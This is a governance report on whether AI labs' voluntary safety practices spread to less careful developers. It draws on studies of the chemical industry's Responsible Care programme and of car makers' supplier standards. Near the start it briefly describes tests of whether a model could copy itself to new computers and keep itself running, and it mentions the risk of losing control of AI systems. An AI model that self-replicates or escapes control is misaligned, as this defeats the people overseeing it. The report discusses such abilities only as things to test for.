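# Whether safety practices spread from careful AI developers to less careful ones

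## How a safety practice could pass from one developer to another

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Since 2023, several have adopted safety practices that no law then required. They test their models for dangerous abilities, publish rules for what they will do if they find any, and let outsiders examine some of their work. Other developers do less, and some do very little. It is unclear whether the careful companies' practices spread to the others, but there is evidence from other industries. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and big buyers of manufactured goods have each tried to raise standards across an industry without waiting for a law, and researchers have measured the results of some of those attempts.

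### The practices, and why the least careful developer matters

This report considers five practices, including testing for dangerous abilities and publishing a safety framework. Developers test, for example, whether a model could walk someone with little training through making a biological weapon, or copy itself to new computers and keep itself running. A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what a good framework contains: the limits beyond which further development is unsafe, the protections needed up to that point, procedures for spotting a limit before a model crosses it, a readiness to pause if protections fall behind, and some way for outsiders to verify all this.

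Developers also protect their models' weights, or trained parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. They publish reports on their models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months that gives its test results, describes its safeguards and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. Some developers also accept outside review, in which people with no financial stake in the company read a nearly complete version of such a report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic commits to this only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it.

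Anthropic also explains in that policy why one company's care is not enough. If a single developer paused to build safeguards while its rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For example, if four developers train their models to refuse help with biological weapons and guard the weights well, but a fifth with an equally capable model does neither, an attacker needs only the fifth model. Partial spread still helps with some other risks. The chance that some company loses control of its own systems presumably falls a little with each developer that takes more care. A careless developer also matters less if its models are far behind the frontier. Failure to adopt known methods may be a bigger part of the problem than missing knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could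 have prevented many recent AI incidents.

### Spread, stalling and hollow adoption

A safety practice spreads when firms that did not start it adopt it in substance, as shown by their conduct. If the practice is safety testing, for example, a rival runs the tests before release, reports the results, including unfavorable ones, and delays or restricts a model because of them. Someone outside the company with real access confirms that it did so. If the rival was already safety-minded, its adoption is weak evidence that practices spread to less careful developers, so the adopters to watch are laggards, firms whose safety practice is well below the best in their industry.

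A practice stalls when adoption stops at some group of firms, such as the largest or those in one country, while others keep releasing comparably capable models without it. The evidence of a stall is a list of adopters that has stopped growing and still omits a capable developer.

Hollow adoption means adopting a practice in name with little change in conduct. A company might publish a framework without any threshold that a test could show has been crossed, release a model without the test results it promised, or miss its own deadline and carry on as before. Hollow adoption is easier to detect where an industry's outcomes can be measured, because members of a programme then improve no faster than similar firms outside it.

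Reading the documents will not settle which of these has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared what companies had published and found that the five frontier companies did not consistently outperform the rest on governance. The leaders may have something to learn, or companies behind the frontier may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out. Conversely, a company that promises little in public may be strict in private. Any conclusion also needs a date, because developers revise their commitments on their own authority, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and a practice that had spread one year may be gone the next.

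### Routes of spread

A safety practice spreads most easily when the developer copying it benefits. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how firms pick up good practices that benefit them privately, either from one another's workshops or from the text of a shared standard. Anthropic's policy makes a limited commitment to this kind of copying. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime. Some practices are also easier to copy than others. Developers can borrow much of their security from ordinary cybersecurity, but deciding how much risk from a frontier model is tolerable, and measuring that risk, may require methods that nobody has yet.

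Peer pressure and norms can lead a firm to adopt a practice even when it sees no private gain. An executive whose company comes out worst in a closed meeting of chief executives is embarrassed, and King and Lenox count this as a form of coercion even though nobody imposes a penalty. A shared code can also change what managers think their job is, so that those at a chemical company come to feel responsible for its products after they leave the plant. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also relied on embarrassment, expecting companies to work hard to avoid falling short of a standard that they had themselves linked to safety. Karnofsky had helped METR devise safety frameworks before joining Anthropic. King and Lenox describe a dispute between scholars who think informal pressure can be enough and those who think a programme without explicit sanctions will fail.

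Safety practices could also spread because firms share a reputation, with outsiders judging every firm in an industry by the conduct of any one of them. After the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, investors marked down other chemical companies too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, attributes the problem to poor information. When the public cannot tell a clean firm from a dirty one, a leader cannot escape blame by being clean, so it has a reason to raise the others' standards. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. This reasoning suggests that the route will be weak if customers can easily tell AI developers apart, because a careful developer can then sell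 its carefulness and has less reason to worry about a rival's lapses.

A buyer, seller or host can require the firms it trades with to adopt a safety practice, and refuse to deal with those that don't. Such a supply-chain requirement binds even a firm that doesn't care what its peers think, but it can conflict with competition law. Lenox mentions a proposal for chemical firms in a safety programme to charge outsiders more for their materials. This would be powerful because chemical firms buy so much from each other, but it would need the state's permission because it looks a lot like a cartel.

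The threat of law can spread a safety practice, because industries often regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation, or on the coercive power of campaigning organisations, to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Once passed, a law also reaches firms that would not have followed another company's example. METR hoped from the start that voluntary frameworks would serve as practice for regulation, and California's SB 53 is one of several measures that now call for frontier developers to publish a framework. Anthropic therefore keeps two documents, one to comply with such laws and a voluntary one for what it considers best practice. These laws make it harder to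 tell whether practices spread by example. If a reluctant company publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it, the law is the direct cause, though the example of more careful companies may have shaped the law.

### Who joins, and who improves

A voluntary programme can attract poor performers because membership hides their performance. This is adverse selection, and King and Lenox call the effect a "smoke screen". Members may also reduce their effort once membership protects them, which is moral hazard. Both problems depend on membership working as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can point to the programme's code and argue in court that it followed accepted practice, and this protection helps most when a firm has the most to hide. In Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, dirtier firms were more likely to be members.

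Lenox sorts firms by whether they take part in a programme and whether they actually improve.

| | Does not take part | Takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Improves its conduct | Loner | Leader |
| Does not improve | Free rider | Laggard |

Leaders sustain the programme. In chemicals they were mostly large companies such as Dow and DuPont, which had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they benefited from the effort even though others exploited it. Free riders stay out but still gain from the better reputation or lighter regulation that the programme brings. Loners improve without joining, perhaps because they are under unusual scrutiny or because joining would associate them with poor performers. Lenox uses "laggard" only for members that do not improve. Here it means any firm well below its industry's best practice, whether or not it is a member, so it includes free riders with poor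 safety.

### What makes a member comply

An invented example shows how checking and penalties sort firms into these groups. A programme's badge is worth B to any firm that joins, and complying with the rules costs C. A firm that joins and ignores the rules loses F if it is caught, which happens with probability p. Joining and complying is worth B − C, joining without complying is worth B − pF on average, and staying out is worth nothing. A member complies only if C is less than pF. A firm joins without complying if both B and C exceed pF.

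Suppose B is 10 and F is 20. A firm that is already fairly careful would pay 6 to comply, and a less careful firm would pay 12.

| Chance of detection (p) | Average cost of cheating (pF) | Firm with C = 6 | Firm with C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Joins, does not comply (8, against 4 for complying) | Joins, does not comply (8, against −2) |
| 0.4 | 8 | Joins and complies (4, against 2 for cheating) | Joins, does not comply (2, against −2) |
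| 0.7 | 14 | Joins and complies (4, against −4) | Stays out (0, against −2 for complying and −4 for cheating) |

A heavier penalty has the same effect as closer inspection. Raising F to 80 while p stays at 0.1 also makes pF equal to 8, so both firms make the same choices as in the middle row.

The laggard never complies, however high pF is, because compliance costs it more than the badge is worth. Stricter enforcement makes it leave the programme instead of cheating. Lenox sees this as the basic weakness of voluntary programmes, since a firm facing punishment can quit. Bringing this firm in would require a badge worth more than 12, compliance that costs less than the badge is worth, or a penalty that also reaches non-members, as a law does. Lenox considers expulsion the most workable way to get rid of non-compliant members, but it needs good monitoring. If an expelled firm loses only the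 badge, F is 10, and even the more careful firm will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 0.6.

### Two opposing expectations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects careful leaders to set norms that others have to match. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that within months of Anthropic's first framework "the other companies all followed suit", and that Anthropic had "set an example for the ecosystem". He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, as opposed to a "race to the bottom", in which they compete to release products quickly (Fortune, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some support, counting 16 developers that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks and at least 20 that have issued public transparency reports.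 But Amodei was describing his own company's influence, and counts of promises and reports don't show whether developers put a practice into effect or adopted it only in name.

Costly safety practices might instead stay confined to cautious firms, which would fall behind for adopting them. The same 2023 document in which METR argued for frameworks also warned that careful companies could slow down while "incautious AI developers move forward as fast as they can". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that because speed brings a laboratory funding, staff and market position, a laboratory is at a disadvantage if it is the only one that lets hostile outsiders try to replicate its safety claims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* extends this argument to firms that have already adopted a practice: "when one lab weakens its safety standards, others face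 market incentives to follow".

Suppose the firm in the invented example with a compliance cost of 6 faces that cost only while its rivals also comply. If they don't, its delays lose it customers and the true cost is 12. With p at 0.4, the firm complies if its rivals do and cheats if they don't. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Clark similarly argued that developers are more likely to take precautions if they trust competitors to do the same, if they lose little when a competitor cheats and gain little by cheating themselves, and if they share both the benefits of safety and the damage from a failure. Under these conditions, both trust and the loss of trust can be self-reinforcing.

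Whether a practice spreads therefore depends heavily on how burdensome it is, and Anthropic's experience includes evidence for and against such spread. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that its safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons had proved feasible for one company acting alone. It did not expect one company to be able to provide the strongest protection of model weights alone, and cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the reasoning is that some of the old commitments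 make sense only if other companies match them. Karnofsky goes further and thinks it is a mistake to get responsible companies to slow down when others will not.

The spread of cheap practices does not help decide between the two views, since both allow for it. If a less careful developer adopted an expensive practice before any law or customer required it, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view. Evidence for the other view would be a careful developer dropping an expensive practice because its rivals had never matched it.

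## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme

American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the government since 1987. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the United States two years later, so researchers can compare members with other chemical firms before and after the programme began. King and Lenox note that such a comparison would be almost impossible in many industries.

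### From a Canadian survey to an American programme

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry, so running clean plants did little for Dow's reputation among them. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the programme to this finding and to a series of accidents that was turning the public against the industry. Dow's David Buzzelli later said of Bhopal that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite his remark as evidence of how executives saw the problem.

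The damage was also financial. Barnett and King point out that the US government charged every chemical producer a fee to clean up the country's toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which firms had filled them. One broker said that after Bhopal, insurers grew wary even of chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public. Chemical makers also invest heavily in plants, so they want to know what the rules will be, and Canada's government was already planning to tighten its law on toxic substances. Large companies with good plants therefore needed other companies to improve, or at least to look better.

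The Canadian programme began before the 1984 Bhopal disaster. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, and a dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the statement as the standard of proper care after an accident. In 1984, a poll showed wide distrust of the industry, and the association made signing a condition of membership. Its members then drafted six detailed codes and revised them six or seven times with a panel of outside experts, environmentalists and labour advocates.

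The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Moritz von Knebel describes the launch in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards. Chief executives toured the country to persuade their peers. The association also tested its publicity on focus groups, and promised a "commitment to improve performance" because polling had shown this was its strongest message.

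Every member of the association had to take part, so the programme covered about 180 firms at once, and these made most of the industry's output. It then spread abroad, to 45 countries by 2000 and later to nearly 70, but often in a weaker form. Moffet and colleagues report that in many countries a firm could belong to the national association without joining the programme, and that many programmes in developing countries did not provide for audits. Even in Canada, most small specialty producers and the hundreds of firms that blend chemicals into other goods did not join.

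### What members had to do before 2002

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and care for products after sale. They specified which procedures and specialists a firm should have, but each firm chose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox observe that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

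Each year, members rated their progress on every code from 1 (no action) to 6 (reviewing practices already in place), and each firm's chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check the ratings. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them" as long as they reported continued progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the early 2000s, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

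Members faced some pressure from their peers. Chief executives compared progress at regional meetings, and leading firms used the meetings to find firms that were behind and offer them help. From 1996, members could also ask for a review by a team from outside the company, though not by independent auditors. About 60% did, and the association did not routinely publish the results. Unlike the nuclear industry's programme, Responsible Care had no government regulator backing it.

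In 1994, Canada's association added outside verification by teams that included industry experts, a representative of the advisory panel and someone who lived near the plant. It also asked one member to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public. The statistical studies below all concern the American programme, so they don't establish how well the stricter Canadian version worked.

### Emissions at members' plants

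King and Lenox used the government's emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large on average and owned about a third of the facilities.

The reports cover chemicals as different as chlorine gas and food coloring, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of the accidental release that triggers emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts for as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions are the standardised gap between its actual emissions and that estimate. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than others of its size and kind.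 A firm's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they had worse scores, were in dirtier branches of the industry, were larger, made little besides chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. This fits the idea that some members were leaders with a reputation to protect and others wanted membership to shield them from criticism, but dirty firms could also have joined because they had the most to learn. King and Lenox also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more fully and only looked dirtier. They found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left.

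To see whether membership helped, King and Lenox estimated how much firms' relative emissions improved each year. In a model that controlled for size, branch, visibility and current emissions, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in the yearly changes. They also ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes any lasting difference between firms. The estimate was still negative but not statistically significant. It depends on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did, so an effect in either direction would have been hard to detect. King and Lenox conclude that they have no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

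The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990. The next table, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates, shows how much that rate rose for each group, in percentage points.

| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Facilities | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Facilities, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

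King and Lenox interpret these results as showing that members improved no faster than they had before the programme, while non-members began to improve faster. They suggest that Responsible Care may have affected non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to the firms outside it.

There are reasons to doubt this. The estimates for facilities suggest that members' progress sped up too, by roughly half as much as non-members'. These figures would also reflect anything else that changed around 1990, the year Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act. And if members looked dirtier in 1990 only because they reported more carefully, they may have had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The slower progress of members is therefore better established than the programme's influence on non-members.

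### Allowing for which firms chose to join

A simple comparison of members and non-members will make the programme look worse than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, and better than it is if firms join that were going to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

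The researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but have no separate effect on pollution at the plant in question. One set of these variables describes the firm's other plants. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, but the pressure in New Jersey gives it no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. The researchers can therefore use pollution in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining.

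This doesn't work for firms with a single plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used whether a firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline. The estimated increase in pollution intensity was similar, at 15.1%.

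The exact figure is less certain than its direction. The earlier version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, found no effect on pollution intensity in most of its models and a 7–9% increase in the toxicity-weighted intensity of air pollution in several. It attributed reductions to the programme at a small group of plants and increases at a much larger group.

The method also assumes that better techniques don't spread between a firm's plants. If they do, the instruments would make the programme look more effective than it was, so this can't explain the increase in pollution. If a firm moved polluting work from closely regulated plants to others, the programme would look less effective than it was. Neither version found that the programme cut pollution on average.

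Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also explain that King and Lenox's figures are hard to interpret because the data on plant size in earlier years depended partly on a ratio that plants reported inconsistently. The ratio was meant to show the change in a plant's output, but a plant whose output fell by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like this tend to hide real effects, which is another reason not to take the insignificant fixed-effects result as evidence that membership made no difference.

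### A better result for accidents

The same two researchers got a much more favorable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

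Before adjustment, members' plants had more accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report yearly rates of 1.59 and 1.12 accidents per 100 plants, respectively, in slides presenting their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The favourable estimate comes from adjusting for differences such as size, pollution, inspections and unionisation, and then for the choice to join. As an instrument for that choice, they used the share of a firm's emissions covered by the Clean Air Act's rules for hazardous air pollutants. A firm that already had to cut those emissions gave up little by promising to do so under Responsible Care. The equipment used to cut them treats gases before they leave the plant and has little to do with the guards and pressure controls that prevent accidents.

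The estimate of 69.3% is probably too high. It is based on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The model also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants.

The model works less well for the 212 accidents that involved leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, or breaches of rules that the codes also covered. It estimates that members' rate of these accidents would have been 6.70 without the programme, which is impossible because it exceeds the model's figure for all accidents. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gives 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. This reduction of slightly under a third is more plausible, although matching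 cannot account for unrecorded differences between the plants.

Members could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, because preventing accidents cost them less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by being attentive. The programme required each chief executive to sign a yearly report and answer to other chief executives, and it required plants to audit their own safety. Workers had good reason to cooperate, and fewer accidents lowered the company's insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the law left several of the reported chemicals unregulated, so a firm often gained nothing by emitting less of them.

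In terms of the invented example in the previous section, accident prevention could pay for itself even if nobody checked, but pollution control needed a real chance of detection and a penalty. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran proposed this explanation after they had their results, and have not tested it practice by practice. It does fit the programme's rules well, because the association was good at getting executives' attention but had almost no means of making them spend money.

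### What the industry gained

Barnett and King measured how much one firm's accident hurt other firms. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. For five days after each accident, they compared the share prices of firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, with the prices expected without the accident.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors had just forgotten Bhopal, and found no sign that time alone explained the change.

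The improvement came because accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. But members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents, so non-members got the same benefit without paying for the programme.

Barnett and King think that communication was the main cause of investors' reaction, though safer plants could also explain it. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and ran an emergency centre that helped coordinate responses to emergencies. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said that the fears had gone, and credited much of the change to the company's openness.

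This is a little worrying given the pollution studies. Shared reputation gave firms a strong reason to start a programme, but they could protect that reputation by reassuring people, which reduced the pressure to do anything more expensive. King and Lenox make a similar point by comparing the industry with a fishing village. Overfishing hurts the fishermen directly, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company only if it damages the company's reputation.

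Members also had fewer planned government safety inspections than non-members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that a plant's current performance does not trigger. These inspections may also have been more lenient for members, although members' overall chance of being inspected was no lower. If membership did reduce accidents, members may have deserved some of this relief. The relief can't directly explain the rise in pollution, because the agency deals with workers' safety. But it does show that membership benefited firms when no outsider had to check whether they followed the codes.

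### Compulsory certification

By 2000 the programme went less far beyond the law than it once had. Von Knebel reports that legislation already required about 13% of its content in the early years and about 75% by 2000. The public also still distrusted the industry. The association reviewed the programme in 2002, and from 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

The auditors examined how a company managed safety and then visited some of its sites. A company with 26 to 40 sites had to have at least six of them checked, and one with more than 40 at least eight. The association could now remove a member that failed to complete certification on time, but each member chose its own auditor.

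Two studies have tested whether compulsory certification made a difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same years. If both groups had cut emissions by 20%, for example, none of the cut would have been attributed to certification. The study found no statistically discernible effect on average.

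Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

These results don't contradict the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents, because they measure only what certification added to an existing programme. Accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who expected outside checks to fix the programme.

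An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client, and auditors of AI companies will have the same problem. Certification also focused on management systems, so a company with excellent procedures for setting and tracking a pollution target could pass its audit even if the target was easy. Where the codes repeated the law, a certified firm was mostly proving that it obeyed the law. The worst penalty was still expulsion, and in the invented example an expelled firm loses only the value of its badge.

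Weak government enforcement may also matter. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had formally committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep those commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

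Their study helps explain Responsible Care, though it was not about the programme. It found that close surveillance made firms' promises more reliable, while Li and Khanna found that Responsible Care members got fewer planned inspections. Executives had adopted the programme partly to hold off new laws, so the commitment was hardly purely voluntary, although that pressure differs somewhat from an explicit threat against one facility. The study's result for facilities with poor records is the most relevant to laggards, because it suggests that self-regulation works worst for the firms that most need to change.

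The American Chemistry Council's own figures can't show whether certified members now do better. The council says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants were 2% higher than in 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had grown by 14%. The 2025 edition reports a 6% reduction since 2017. Neither edition compares members with non-members, and the totals can change because different plants are reporting.

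### The case for the programme

Moffet and colleagues give the best account of what Responsible Care did well. In Canada, large companies showed smaller ones how to set up systems to control emissions, even though some were uneasy about helping competitors. This lowered the cost of compliance and brought in firms that might otherwise have found the programme too difficult.

Canadian members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Legal limits, compulsory reporting and government programmes account for part of that fall. But members and outsiders, including government officials and environmental advocates, told Moffet and colleagues that Responsible Care had helped ensure that all members cut emissions, not only a few leaders. If they are right, the programme helped spread good practice to less careful firms. This evidence comes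 from interviews and has no comparison group, so it is much weaker than the American statistics, but the Canadian programme had more outside scrutiny than the American one.

Managers' sense of their responsibilities also seems to have changed. Interviews at three Canadian companies found more careful decisions, changes to pay schemes that had rewarded the wrong behavior, and a grudging willingness to give up sales to customers who did not meet the programme's standards. Companies lose money by turning away customers, so this is harder to dismiss as publicity. It is less clear how far these attitudes spread. In a 1995 survey by the American association, 35% of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was. The same year, a Canadian member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under the country's federal environmental law.

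Defenders can also point to the programme's influence on law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American association added a Security Code, which sorted plants into four levels of risk and required members to assess how vulnerable each plant was. Von Knebel reports that a later federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, adopted the code's risk levels and vulnerability assessments, and kept the assessments' name. It used government inspectors instead of outside verifiers. A practice that began with members thus became a legal requirement for high-risk plants, including those owned by non-members.

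A voluntary programme can also hinder legislation. In Canada, critics complained that the association used Responsible Care to argue against giving the government stronger powers over toxic substances. Moffet and colleagues found that critics objected more often to this use of the programme's success than to any of its failures.

Von Knebel thinks the chemical industry's experience supports introducing AI standards early, even if they are weak, because Responsible Care's early rules became stricter over time. The case study suggests focusing on the few most influential AI companies, with an especially responsible one leading, and using liability for harm as an incentive. It also warns that weak standards can create a false sense of security and that standards become outdated faster when technology changes quickly.

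The argument for starting with weak standards is less persuasive given the timing and results. Outside certification became compulsory for American members only after about 15 years, and the two studies of that change found no measurable improvement from it. An AI developer could release many generations of models in 15 years. The Security Code is a better precedent because the government turned it into binding rules within a few years and checked compliance itself.

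## Large buyers that required standards of their suppliers

Responsible Care's heaviest penalty was expulsion, and an expelled firm could keep selling its chemicals. A large customer, by contrast, can threaten to stop buying from a firm. Some large buyers have used this threat to impose environmental and safety standards on their suppliers, and researchers have measured how the suppliers responded.

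### How a customer's demand reaches unwilling firms

In a supply-chain requirement, a buyer names a standard and a deadline, and an auditor then checks each supplier against the standard. A supplier that fails must fix the problems or lose orders, so even an unwilling supplier has a reason to comply if it wants the contract.

Suppose the less careful firm in the earlier invented example, which would pay 12 to comply, has a contract worth 30 with a buyer that now demands compliance. It gets nothing if it refuses and 18 if it complies. If it pretends to comply, it keeps the 30 unless an audit catches it, so pretending is worth less on average than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 0.4. Above that chance, a firm that would have stayed out of a voluntary programme does best by complying.

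The result changes if another customer would pay 25 for the same goods without requiring any standards. The firm then loses only 5 by refusing or getting caught, so it will never pay 12 to comply, however good the audits are.

Sellers can make similar demands of their customers. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the code for American chemical distributors directs members to "cease doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent" with it. The certification scheme for American fertiliser dealers might let sellers do the same. Customers' demands may also explain some adoption that looks voluntary. Only about a third of the American textile association's members joined its optional environmental programme, and Nash reports that those members tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes.

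### Ford, General Motors and their parts suppliers

In 1999, Ford and General Motors announced on the same day that suppliers selling parts directly to them would have to adopt the environmental management standard ISO 14001. DaimlerChrysler made the same demand, and the deadline was 2003. Ford had already imposed a common system on its own plants. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that the company had 140 manufacturing sites in 26 countries, and that it was easier to standardise how they managed pollution than how much they emitted.

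To meet ISO 14001, a plant must write an environmental policy, assess its effects on the environment, set goals, assign responsibility for them, train its workers and record progress. It must also commit to obeying the law and to continued improvement, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. An outside auditor certifies the plant and visits five more times over three years. Certification cost from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a large one, not counting any changes to the plant.

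*The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) studied 3,152 first-tier supplier plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico. By June 2003, 861 of them (27%) had ISO 14001 certificates. Certification was spreading quickly among the American plants, where the share had risen from 4.8% in 2000, but nearly three quarters of all the plants missed the deadline set by their industry's biggest customers.

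Plants that sold to Ford, General Motors or DaimlerChrysler were not significantly more likely to certify than plants that didn't. The requirement might have had little effect, but many plants in the comparison group were under pressure too. Toyota gave preference to certified suppliers, and Nissan asked its suppliers to set up environmental management systems.

Plants were more likely to certify if they depended on the car makers or belonged to new firms. Delmas and Montiel estimated that in 2002 a plant making specialised assemblies, such as seats or brake parts, had a 30% chance of being certified, compared with 23% for plants making more general products, such as paint or raw steel. Plants owned by firms no more than six years old had a 44% chance, compared with 25% for those owned by older firms. Delmas and Montiel think new firms used the certificate to win the trust of customers who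 didn't yet know them.

Certification was also more common at American plants that had to report their toxic emissions publicly. It was less common at plants that had many customers outside the car industry or made parts that many competitors also made.

Delmas and Montiel suggest that suppliers may not have believed the car makers' threat. The car makers' trade group warned that missing the deadline could affect future purchases. At Ford, a supplier without a certificate could lose its preferred status, which put its business at risk but did not end it. The car makers had been tougher about quality certificates and had punished suppliers that lacked them. Of the plants in the study, 62% were certified to the car makers' own quality standard, QS 9000. Defective parts also hurt a car maker more directly than a supplier's pollution does, so suppliers had good reason to think their customers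 cared more about quality.

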